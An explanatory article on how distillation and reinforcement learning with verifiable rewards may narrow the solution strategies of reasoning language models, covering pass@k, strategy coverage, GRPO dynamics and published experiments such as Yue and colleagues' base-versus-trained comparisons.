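# Does training on reasoning traces make language models reason alike? Distillation, reinforcement learning and the range of solution strategies

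## How reasoning models are trained and what it means for their reasoning to narrow

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. It generates the trace as it does any text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one according to those probabilities. Because of this random draw, a model given the same problem twice will usually write two different traces. They may differ only in phrasing, or they may use different mathematics or reach different answers. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over possible solutions, and training changes that distribution.

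Developers mostly train reasoning models in two ways. In distillation, a model learns to imitate the reasoning traces of a stronger one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model produces its own answers and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. Both raise accuracy, often by a lot. In their standard form, neither rewards a model for keeping more than one way of solving a problem, so researchers have asked whether a trained model solves problems in fewer ways than before, and whether models with similar training come to reason alike.

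Reasoning traces can be very long. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model of that name, reports results on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it answers, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Several thousand tokens leave room for false starts, checks and changes of plan, and training can shape all of these as well as the answer.

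### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce reasoning traces written by a teacher model. The standard historical example is DeepSeek's work on R1, where the teacher was an intermediate version of R1 that had completed a first stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers gathered a large set of problems, sampled several responses to each from the teacher, and kept only the correct ones. They checked many final answers with a simple rule and used a second DeepSeek model to compare other responses with reference answers. They also removed traces that mixed languages, ran to long paragraphs or contained blocks of code, because they found these hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples. The researchers added roughly 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, for a total of 804,745.

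DeepSeek then trained six smaller models from the openly available Qwen and Llama families on this collection, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). At every position in a trace, SFT adjusts the student's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the next token the teacher wrote. Each student went through the data two or three times, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

SFT makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote, including the choice of method, the order of the steps and any habit of stopping to recheck. It does not test whether the student can solve a problem. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, distinguish between the reasoning patterns and the domain knowledge in a teacher's traces. A student may learn a theorem it lacked as well as a way of working.

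Distillation became popular because it takes little compute and works well. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary-school students, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%. A base model of the same size and family scored 47.0% after DeepSeek instead trained it directly with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

Two features of the recipe could narrow the range of strategies the students learned. First, the filters selected traces for correctness and legibility but not for variety of method, so five correct traces for one problem could all use the same idea. Second, all six students, from two different model families, were trained on one teacher's output. If the teacher tended to approach a type of problem in a particular way, all six could have learned to do the same.

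### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

RLVR requires only problems whose answers a program can check, so it needs no teacher. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a verifier that returns a reward of 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. The verifier compares the answer to a mathematics problem with a known answer, and it checks code by running it against tests. Training then adjusts the model to increase its average reward.

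A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each problem the model samples a group of complete answers, which researchers call rollouts, and the verifier scores each of them. The algorithm then works out how far each rollout stands above or below its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the score of rollout i, the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group, and A_i is the rollout's "advantage". The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87. If all 16 are wrong, they have the same score, and the reward from that problem has no influence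 on the update. As Kim and colleagues point out, this happens mostly on hard problems, so the easier problems in a batch largely determine the update.

The division by the standard deviation is disputed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop it because it introduces a bias on questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Without the division, however, a rare success on a hard question counts for less, and such a success is one place where an unusual method might first appear.

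DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where a learned reward model scored 64 answers per question. GRPO uses the average score of each group of answers in place of a separate "value model", which the older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) uses to predict rewards and which is usually about as large as the model being trained. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, with 16 answers per question and simple rules for the reward instead of a learned model. R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. GRPO with a verifier's yes-or-no rewards is still used, for instance in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

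GRPO also restrains changes to the model in two ways. It limits how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of a rollout, and it penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model. In the R1-Zero run, DeepSeek set the penalty low and replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, such a penalty slows the drift but doesn't tie the final model to the original, so it can't be relied on to preserve whatever variety the original had.

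R1-Zero's reward depended only on the final answer, apart from a bonus for correct formatting. GRPO therefore gives two correct rollouts in the same group the same advantage, even if one is algebraic and the other geometric. However, the method that appears more often among the correct rollouts receives more reinforcement overall.

Developers often combine the two kinds of training. R1 itself went through alternating stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports GRPO runs that start from the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models. When a study compares a model before and after a training stage, the "base model" is the version before that stage, so it may already have been distilled from a teacher.

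### What can narrow, and where

Consider a short problem. Two numbers x and y add up to 4. What is the smallest possible value of x² + y²?

One solution substitutes y = 4 − x, which gives x² + (4 − x)² = 2x² − 8x + 16 = 2(x − 2)² + 8. A square is never negative, so the smallest value is 8, at x = y = 2.

Another solution is geometric. The pairs of numbers that add up to 4 form a straight line in the plane, and x² + y² is the squared distance from the origin to a point on that line. The perpendicular from the origin meets the line at the nearest point, (2, 2), where the squared distance is 8.

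Another version is "Call the second number b, so the first must be 4 − b. Adding the squares and tidying up leaves eight plus twice the square of b − 2. The total can never drop below eight."

The last text gives the same solution as the substitution that opened the list, although a program that compares words would rate the two as quite different. Only the geometric argument takes a different approach. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) captures this distinction by defining two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, problem setup or viewpoint.

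The shallowest level at which reasoning might narrow is wording. If a model always names its unknown x and opens with the same phrase, its surface diversity has fallen, but it has not lost any solution methods.

Reasoning style, which lies a little deeper, consists of recurring habits such as the order of steps, self-checks and backtracking. Training can change style a great deal even when no one is aiming for a particular style. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in R1-Zero's output and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent only after about step 8,000. A model could acquire this habit and apply it equally to algebraic and geometric solutions, so a more uniform style does not imply fewer methods.

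A solution strategy is the method behind a correct solution. A model that once solved the problem above in both ways and now only uses substitution has lost a strategy, even if it answers 8 every time. Problem coverage is the share of problems that a model can solve at least once within a given number of samples. Losing a strategy reduces coverage only if the model's remaining strategies fail on some problems that the lost one could solve.

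Real traces do not always fit a single strategy. In one sample DeepSeek printed from its distillation data, the task is to minimise a sum of square roots. The trace begins with a geometric picture, a path built from right-angled triangles, then switches to calculus at the word "Alternatively" and finishes with Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for optimising under a constraint. The solution comes from calculus, so it would presumably be classified as calculus in a count of strategies. Counting only the final method would miss the geometric approach that the trace began.

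Reasoning can narrow across repeated samples from one model or across a population of models, and either can happen without the other. If five of ten models always substitute and the other five always draw the picture, each model is as narrow as it could be, but the population keeps both strategies. If all ten models instead use each method half the time, no single model is narrow, but they all reason alike. The first case should worry someone who samples many attempts from one model. The second may be a greater concern for someone who uses one model to check another, since the checker could share the other model's blind spots.

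### Measuring problem coverage with pass@k

Problem coverage is usually measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The measure became established in research on code generation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) applied it to Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. More recent reasoning models also score higher with more attempts. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 at pass@1 and 90.0% at pass@64.

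If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of p into the formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead sample n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k wrong answers when c of the n are correct. C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is therefore the share of picks that contain no correct answer. With 16 samples of which 2 are correct, there are 1,820 ways to pick four, and 1,001 of them miss both correct answers, so the estimate of pass@4 is 45%. The shortcut 1 − (1 − p)^k, with p = 2/16, gives 41%. Chen and colleagues' estimator is unbiased because it averages over all picks of k answers,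 and each pick is a set of k independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the samples must be independent draws from the model and that n should be reasonably large relative to k.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems with probability 0.1 per attempt. After training, it solves seven of them with probability 0.6 per attempt and never solves the other three. The base model's pass@k is 1 − 0.9^k, and the trained model's is 0.7 × (1 − 0.4^k).

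| k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 68.2% |
| 11 | 68.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 71.8% | 70.0% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 70.0% |

With one attempt, the trained model is four times as accurate as the base model. Its curve then flattens at 70%, because more attempts never solve the three lost problems, while the base model's curve keeps climbing. The two curves cross between k = 11 and k = 12. Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models, and it set off much of the debate.

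If the evaluation had stopped at k = 4, the trained model would have looked better at every k. This matters for reading published results because many evaluations use few samples. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, for example, reports only pass@1 and pass@4. Even in that range, a variant called GRPO-CARE leads plain GRPO by half a point at pass@1 but trails it by 1.1 points at pass@4, although differences that small may be noise.

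The word "never" in the example is an idealisation, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would produce a correct solution. A useful definition of what a model can solve therefore needs a threshold. Kim and colleagues treat a problem as out of a model's reach if none of 256 samples is correct, which gives 95% confidence that the chance of success per attempt is below about 1.2%.

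Guessing also causes problems, because a faulty chain of thought in mathematics can still produce the right number. This happens more often when a model has more attempts.

The height of a pass@k curve, and possibly the point where two curves cross, also depends partly on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how evenly draws are spread over the possible tokens. A higher temperature produces more varied samples. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

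### Why pass@k does not count strategies

Pass@k measures whether at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It doesn't measure how the model reached that answer, so it can rise even as the model loses strategies.

In the earlier example of two numbers that add up to 4, suppose that in a single attempt the base model reaches the answer by substitution with probability 0.15, by the geometric argument with probability 0.15, and otherwise goes wrong. After training, it succeeds by substitution with probability 0.6 and no longer uses geometry. Pass@1 doubles from 30% to 60%, and pass@4 rises from 76% to 97%. The trained model leads at every k, because 1 − 0.4^k always exceeds 1 − 0.7^k. Since the two pass@k curves never cross, comparing them doesn't reveal that the model has lost a method.

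Strategy coverage, the expected number of distinct strategies in a fixed number of correct samples, does show the loss. For four correct samples, it is 2 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 1.875 for the base model and 1 for the trained model. Because the measure uses only correct samples, the trained model's higher accuracy cannot hide the loss.

Lee and colleagues found the same divergence in a real model. After they trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GRPO, its pass@32 on a set of olympiad problems rose from 60.3% to 64.4%, while the average number of strategies in 16 correct samples fell from 2.30 to 1.79. They relied on another language model to sort solutions by strategy, and they measured the two quantities on different sets of problems, so the model may not have lost strategies on the problems where its pass@32 improved.

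## Theory: why training on correct answers can concentrate on few strategies

RLVR gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model used substitution or geometry, so the reward alone doesn't explain why the model that Lee and colleagues trained with GRPO lost strategies. Theorists look for the explanation in how training turns rewards into changes in probability. Most of their results are proofs about simplified models in which each strategy is a single option with its own probability. Several of these results seem to conflict because the simplifications leave out different things.

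### What the reward leaves open

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, begin with the quantity that RLVR maximises. For a single problem and a reward of 0 or 1, the average reward is the total probability of a correct solution:

J(π) = sum of π(y) over all correct solutions y

Here π is the model's probability distribution over solutions, or policy. The theorem states that every policy with all its probability on correct solutions is a stationary point of J, meaning that the gradient gives no direction for improvement. This is because J cannot exceed 1 and every such policy reaches 1. A model that always uses substitution therefore scores the same as one that splits its answers evenly between ten methods, if all their answers are correct. GRPO's advantages likewise do not depend on which method produced a correct answer.

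The result does not depend on the model's architecture, and a weaker form holds before training is complete: moving probability from one correct solution to another leaves J unchanged at any level of accuracy. But the theorem is compatible with both varied and narrow outcomes, and whether a model narrows to a few strategies depends on the path that training takes.

### An optimum that preserves the ratio

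Suppose training also penalises departure from the base model π₀. The objective becomes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. Written out, the objective is the sum over all solutions of π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))]. Now define a new distribution

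π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

in which the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses to connect reinforcement learning with distribution matching. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. The unique optimum is therefore the base distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, which researchers call an exponential tilt.

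Suppose a base model solves a problem by strategy A 20% of the time and by strategy B 5% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 75%. If exp(1/β) is 12, so that β is about 0.4, the tilt multiplies both correct strategies by 12 and leaves the wrong answers alone, giving weights of 240, 60 and 75. After rescaling, A has 64%, B has 16% and wrong answers have 20%. Accuracy has risen from 25% to 80%, but A is still four times as likely as B, so strategy coverage in four correct samples stays at 1.59.

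Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove that in this setting each correct solution gains probability in proportion to what it had in the base model. They call this "reinforcement bias" and count it among the causes of lost diversity. In the example, A gains 44 points and B gains 11. But proportional gains don't change the odds between A and B. Nor do they change the paper's measure of diversity, which depends only on the relative probabilities of the correct solutions.

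Two claims that sound incompatible also rest on the tilt. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the shrinking of a distribution onto a few outcomes, because every solution with some probability in the base model keeps some at the optimum. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues also treat reinforcement learning as matching a target distribution, but they argue that with a weak penalty and equal rewards, the target itself tends to be concentrated.

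Both claims are consistent with the formula. A probability of one in a million is not zero, and if a base model makes A 10,000 times as likely as B, the optimum keeps that ratio when their rewards are equal. A small β also magnifies small differences in reward. At β = 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a solution's probability relative to another's by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The penalty can therefore preserve the base model's variety if rewards are equal, but it can't create variety that the base model lacks.

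### The feedback loop from rollouts

Training would have to account for every possible solution to reach the tilt, but GRPO learns only from the solutions it samples. In a group of eight rollouts from the base model in the example, B is absent with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, while A is absent only about 17% of the time.

Gai and colleagues analyse a simple version of this problem, in which training draws one set of samples from the base model and treats every solution outside it as if it had earned no reward. If the set contains A but not B, only A's weight is multiplied by 12. A then has a probability of 75%, B 1.6% and wrong answers 23.4%, so the ratio of A to B goes from 4:1 to 48:1. They prove that, in general, a correct solution with a higher base probability is at least as likely to be among those that gain. The effect is weaker in GRPO, which keeps drawing new rollouts, so a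 strategy that one group missed may turn up in the next. B disappears only if the small disadvantages accumulate.

Lochab and colleagues show how they could. In their model each strategy has its own adjustable score, and a softmax function converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A group of eight rollouts contains 1.6 instances of A on average and 0.4 of B. Each instance raises the score of its strategy by the same amount, so A's score rises more. With K rollouts per group, the expected change in log(π_A/π_B) after one update is

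η × a × K × (π_A − π_B)

where η is the step size and a is the advantage of a correct rollout. The change is positive whenever A is ahead, and a bigger lead makes the next change bigger.

Training can concentrate on one strategy even when all of them start out equally likely. With two equally likely strategies, eight correct rollouts split evenly only 27% of the time, and any other split gives one strategy a lead. Lochab and colleagues ran GRPO on a toy problem with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability. The output that was most likely at the start took over, and when all three started equally likely, which one took over was arbitrary.

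They call the loss irreversible once a strategy's probability is far below 1/K, because the strategy then hardly ever appears in a group. "Unlikely to reverse" would be more accurate, since the chance of sampling it is never exactly zero. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) show that recovery gets harder as a strategy becomes rare, because the expected size of the update to its score shrinks at least in proportion to its probability.

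Larger groups would make B's absences less common but would not restore the ratio. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, remove sampling noise altogether and let the scores follow the exact gradient of the average reward. They find that

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is the probability of an outcome and a its advantage, here the reward minus the current average. For two correct strategies, both advantages equal 1 minus the accuracy. The more probable strategy therefore pulls ahead even though its reward is no higher.

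One can solve this equation for the running example, treating all wrong answers as a single option. The table compares the solution with the tilt at the same accuracy.

| Accuracy | Tilt: A and B | Exact gradient: A and B | Strategy coverage in four correct samples, exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (base) | 20% and 5% | 20% and 5% | 1.59 |
| 80% | 64% and 16% | 73.4% and 6.6% | 1.29 |
| 99% | 79.2% and 19.8% | 97.1% and 1.9% | 1.07 |

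The ratio of A's probability to B's rises from 4:1 to about 11:1 by 80% accuracy, and to about 51:1 by 99%. B's own probability also rises at first, because the wrong answers lose so much of theirs. One step in Lochab and colleagues' argument, that a correct strategy loses probability whenever a group happens not to contain it, therefore needs qualifying. If the wrong answers in the group lose more probability than A gains, B's probability can rise, though it reliably falls relative to A's.

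d'Aliberti and colleagues state that if one correct strategy in this model starts strictly ahead of the others, both accuracy and that strategy's share of the correct answers tend to 100% in the long run. They also show that MaxRL and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation follow the same average path at different speeds. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reports a related effect for a mixture of fixed policies, where training promotes equally good policies faster if they start with a larger weight.

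### How far the winner-takes-all results reach

Sinha and colleagues state that the equation holds "as long as the objective remains expected return", although they describe the collapse as inevitable whatever the algorithm or regularisation. A KL penalty changes the objective, and the penalised optimum keeps the 4:1 ratio. Lochab and colleagues' theorem doesn't conflict with this result either, because they set the penalty to zero throughout.

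Actual training runs fall somewhere in between. For example, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a low penalty and replaced the reference copy during training. If the ratio in the example had drifted to 11:1 by the time DeepSeek replaced the copy, the penalty would then have held the model near 11:1 instead of pulling it back towards 4:1.

The drift also depends on the update rule. In the equation above, it comes from the factor p in front of each advantage, which makes an ordinary gradient step change a strategy's score in proportion to its current probability. Mirror descent has no such factor, so equally rewarded strategies gain equally in score and the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that mirror descent follows the exponential tilt exactly and adds that GRPO stays very close to it. But the argument for GRPO inserts GRPO's advantages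 into the mirror-descent update, which leaves out the factor that produces the drift. Nobody has yet shown whether the ordinary gradient step or mirror descent is closer to how a large network trains with a modern optimiser.

Sinha and colleagues tested the mechanism in a slightly richer setting, a grid on which a model moves step by step and earns a reward at its final position. The two-dimensional grid had four equally good regions, but the model trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, despite a bonus for randomness. This supports the mechanism, though a grid is very different from a mathematical argument thousands of tokens long.

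d'Aliberti and colleagues are explicit about what their analysis omits, including the KL penalty, clipping, finite step sizes and the sharing of parameters between strategies. The last omission is probably the most serious. A language model has no separate score for "geometry". It produces a geometric solution through a long series of token choices, and many of the same parameters serve its algebraic solutions. Reinforcing one method could raise or lower another, and the theory doesn't say which.

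A model could vary its wording more while using fewer strategies, so measuring token probabilities doesn't show whether its range of strategies has narrowed. Liu gives a numerical example in which entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, falls from 2.77 to 2.14 for strategies but rises from 6.85 to 7.27 for tokens.

### When problems share strategies

Losing B does not reduce accuracy on a problem that A also solves, so the loop described above does not by itself explain a pass@k crossover of the kind that Yue and colleagues reported. Liu proves that if each problem had its own policy and training followed the exact gradient, the probability of success would never fall on any problem, and the trained model could not fall behind the base model at any k. A crossover requires training on some problems to affect others.

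Liu's model makes this connection as strong as possible by using one set of strategies and one set of weights for all problems. For each problem x, it draws a strategy j according to those weights, and that strategy solves the problem with probability q_xj. Raising the weight of one strategy necessarily takes weight from others.

Suppose a model has two strategies for a set of ten problems. Substitution solves eight of them half the time, and geometry solves only the other two, also half the time. The base model uses substitution on 80% of attempts and geometry on 20%, so its success rates are 40% on the first eight problems and 10% on the last two, for a pass@1 of 34%. Training favours substitution because it succeeds more often across all ten problems (40% against 10%). When the split reaches 95% and 5%, pass@1 is 38.5%, but success on the last two problems has dropped to 2.5%. The trained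 model solves more problems on average with up to three attempts at each, but the base model is ahead with four (76.5% to 75.8%) and with sixteen (96.3% to 86.7%).

Liu's first theorem assumes "exclusive specialisation", meaning that each strategy is the only one that can solve some group of problems. Under this assumption, any change in the strategies' weights that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problems, because at least one strategy loses weight and the problems that only it can solve are then solved less often. The other strategies' success rates on those problems need not be exactly zero. With M strategies, it is enough that each has problems it solves with probability at least d, that every other strategy solves those problems with probability at most ε, and that (M − 1) × ε is less than d/2.

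Even when each strategy is the best at something, all the weight can move to one strategy without lowering success on any problem. Liu's counterexample has three problems and three strategies. Two strategies are specialists, and the third is best on the last problem and solves the first two 96% of the time. Moving all the weight from the specialists (60% from one and 40% from the other) to the third strategy leaves success on the first problem unchanged and raises it on the other two. The average gain is 17.3 points. A strategy at least as good as all the others on every problem can also take all the weight without causing any loss.

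Liu adds a condition for a crossover, called "fine coverage". The problems that were hardest for the base model must be solvable only by strategies whose average success across all problems is below the base model's pass@1. Geometry meets this condition in the example, since its average success is 10% and the base model's pass@1 is 34%. Training by exponential tilt then reduces the weight of every strategy that could solve the hardest problems. At large k, both models have solved nearly everything else, so these problems dominate the comparison and the base model must eventually lead.

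Fine coverage is sufficient for a crossover but not necessary. If substitution solved the last two problems 10% of the time, fine coverage would fail, but the success rate on them would still drop from 18% to 12% and the base model would still do better at large k. Liu's simulation results without fine coverage are not entirely consistent. The main text reports no crossovers in 400 instances, while the appendix reports them in 15% of instances.

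Liu also calculates how much of the gain in pass@1 must be given up to avoid the loss. Under exclusive specialisation, requiring that no problem get worse eliminates the whole gain. In the ten-problem example, the weights would have to stay at 80% and 20%. If each problem's success rate could fall to half its original value, the weights could move to 90% and 10%, and pass@1 would reach 37%.

The least realistic assumption in this example is that the model chooses strategies without regard to the problem. A language model reads the problem before it writes anything. If it learned to use substitution on the first eight problems and geometry on the last two, it would succeed half the time on each of the ten. Pass@1 would rise to 50%, the success rate would not fall on any problem, and pass@k would be higher than before training at every k. In Liu's terms, "look at the problem and pick the suitable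 method" is a strategy that dominates the others, so the theorem allows a gain without a loss.

Liu's subtitle, "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price", is therefore much stronger than the theorems. They show that raising pass@1 lowers pass@k if strategies are specialised and the model cannot tell which problem needs which strategy. Real models presumably lie between that extreme and a separate policy for every problem. They may recognise familiar types of problem but apply a general habit to unusual ones, for which the shared-weights model seems a reasonable approximation. Liu trained no language model, and the only outside evidence is a set of published pass@k curves for one model, which cross on one benchmark but not on another.

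### Distillation copies its sample

Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of traces has no comparable feedback loop. The data contains the same number of geometric traces however unlikely the student is to produce one, so a rare strategy keeps the same influence on training.

Fine-tuning raises the average log-probability of the teacher's traces. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) explains that this is the same as minimising KL(q ‖ π), where q is the distribution of the demonstrations and π is the student. This is the forward KL divergence, which strongly penalises a student for giving very low probability to something present in the data. Suppose 80% of the traces for a type of problem use strategy A and 20% use strategy B. A student that matches these proportions has an average loss of 0.50 on the choice of strategy. If it gives B a probability of only 2%,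 the loss is 0.80, and at 0.1% it is 1.38. The loss grows without limit as the probability of B approaches zero.

Penalised reinforcement learning minimises the divergence in the reverse direction, KL(π ‖ π*). The direction affects the result only when the model isn't flexible enough to match its target, despite the reverse direction's reputation for making models settle on a few peaks.

The guarantee for distillation thus covers only the strategies in the training set, in the proportions in which they occur there, and not others that the teacher could have used. The range of strategies can narrow at several points before the student's training begins.

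One factor is the number of traces per problem. If the teacher uses method B 20% of the time, a single random trace per problem will leave 80% of problems without an example of B. Four traces leave 41% without one, and eight leave 17%. These gaps may not narrow the student's range of methods, because B still makes up a fifth of all traces. A student that generalises across similar problems could learn to use both methods on each of them, whereas one that memorises single traces would learn only one method per problem. Choosing the teacher's most probable trace instead of a random one would be worse, because it could remove B entirely.

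Lowering the sampling temperature can have a similar effect. If the choice between A and B depends on a single token, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, so 4:1 becomes 16:1 and B's share falls from 20% to about 6%. In a full trace, a lower temperature also changes every later choice and might help a fragile method reach the right answer more often, so an overall drop in B's share is plausible but not certain.

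Filtering for correct answers favours whichever strategy succeeds more often. If a teacher tries A and B equally, and A succeeds 90% of the time and B 45%, the retained traces will favour A by 2:1. If a student copies these proportions and then serves as the next teacher, with the same success rates, the second round gives 4:1 and the third 8:1. These ratios depend on the assumption that B succeeds less often, which may not hold for real strategies. Filters for legibility can also remove methods. DeepSeek's filter against code blocks, for instance, would have removed any approach that depended on writing code.

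When a model produces its own training data, the feedback loop can return. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) analyses this case for a finite set of actions. Late in training, each update raises the score of a better-than-average action by at least an amount proportional to that action's current probability. The same kind of factor drives the winner-takes-all results.

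The last route is the choice of teachers. If a student is trained on the pooled traces of two teachers, one of which always uses A and the other always B, its target is an even mixture. With only the first teacher, the target contains no B. How a method combines teachers also matters, as *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) shows for self-distillation, where the teachers are copies of one model given different solutions. In the forward direction, the best student takes the ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities for each next token, so an option survives if any teacher gives it a high probability. The reverse direction leads to a geometric average, which is high only for options that have a reasonable probability under every teacher. Suppose one teacher gives A 89%, B 1% and C 10%, and another swaps the figures for A and B. The ordinary average gives A and B 45% each. Under the geometric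 average, C is the most likely option at about 35%, although it was neither teacher's most likely option.

By the same theory, distillation can also widen a student's range. A student that never used B will learn it if the teacher's traces contain it, whereas reinforcement learning on the student's own rollouts can reinforce B only after the student has produced it. DeepSeek's six students shared one training set, and therefore one target, but they would become identical only if each fit that target perfectly. They began as different models and trained only briefly, so experiments are needed to measure how much of their earlier behavior remained.

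## Repeated sampling before and after reinforcement learning

Theory doesn't settle how often a trained model falls behind its base model at large k. In April 2025 Yue and colleagues measured this by sampling from models before and after RLVR, up to 1,024 times per problem, and comparing the pass@k curves. DeepSeek's researchers had noticed a similar trend while developing GRPO, but only for one model on two mathematics benchmarks.

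The main comparison used models that other groups had trained and released. For mathematics, the base models were Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Their RLVR counterparts came from SimpleRLZoo, which applied GRPO to two collections of mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues added Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RLVR models with high scores on AIME 2024. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME.

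Both versions of each model received the same prompt, with no worked examples, and used the same sampling settings. The temperature was 0.6, and each answer could be up to 16,384 tokens long. Top-p was 0.95, so the model drew each token only from the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

On all six benchmarks, the trained models led at k = 1, and the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the trained model led by nearly 30 points at k = 1, but the base model still overtook it. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one accounts for 3.3 points of the score.

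The same pattern appeared in code generation and in mathematics problems with images. For these tasks, the "base" models had already had some fine-tuning, and one was DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled student. The code results are important because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

### What happens as training continues

To follow coverage during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and kept another 821 for testing. They used GRPO with 8 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty.

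| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 / pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 / pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. Over the same steps, pass@1 on the test problems rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. The first 150 steps had raised pass@1 on the test problems by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8 points, or about seven problems. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, the trained model was ahead of the base model at k = 256 after 150 steps but behind it after 300, so the comparison depended on when training stopped.

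Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, and measured how far each trained model's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256. The shortfall varied little between algorithms but much more between benchmarks. It was 41 to 45 points on the Omni-MATH test problems and 21 to 23 points on MATH500. Yue and colleagues conclude that current algorithms are far from making full use of what the base model can already do. Their comparison treats the base model's pass@256 as a ceiling, which assumes that training adds nothing new.

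The main finding, that the base model does better at large k, did not hold in every comparison with these six models. Three of them slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems, and all six slightly exceeded it on MATH500.

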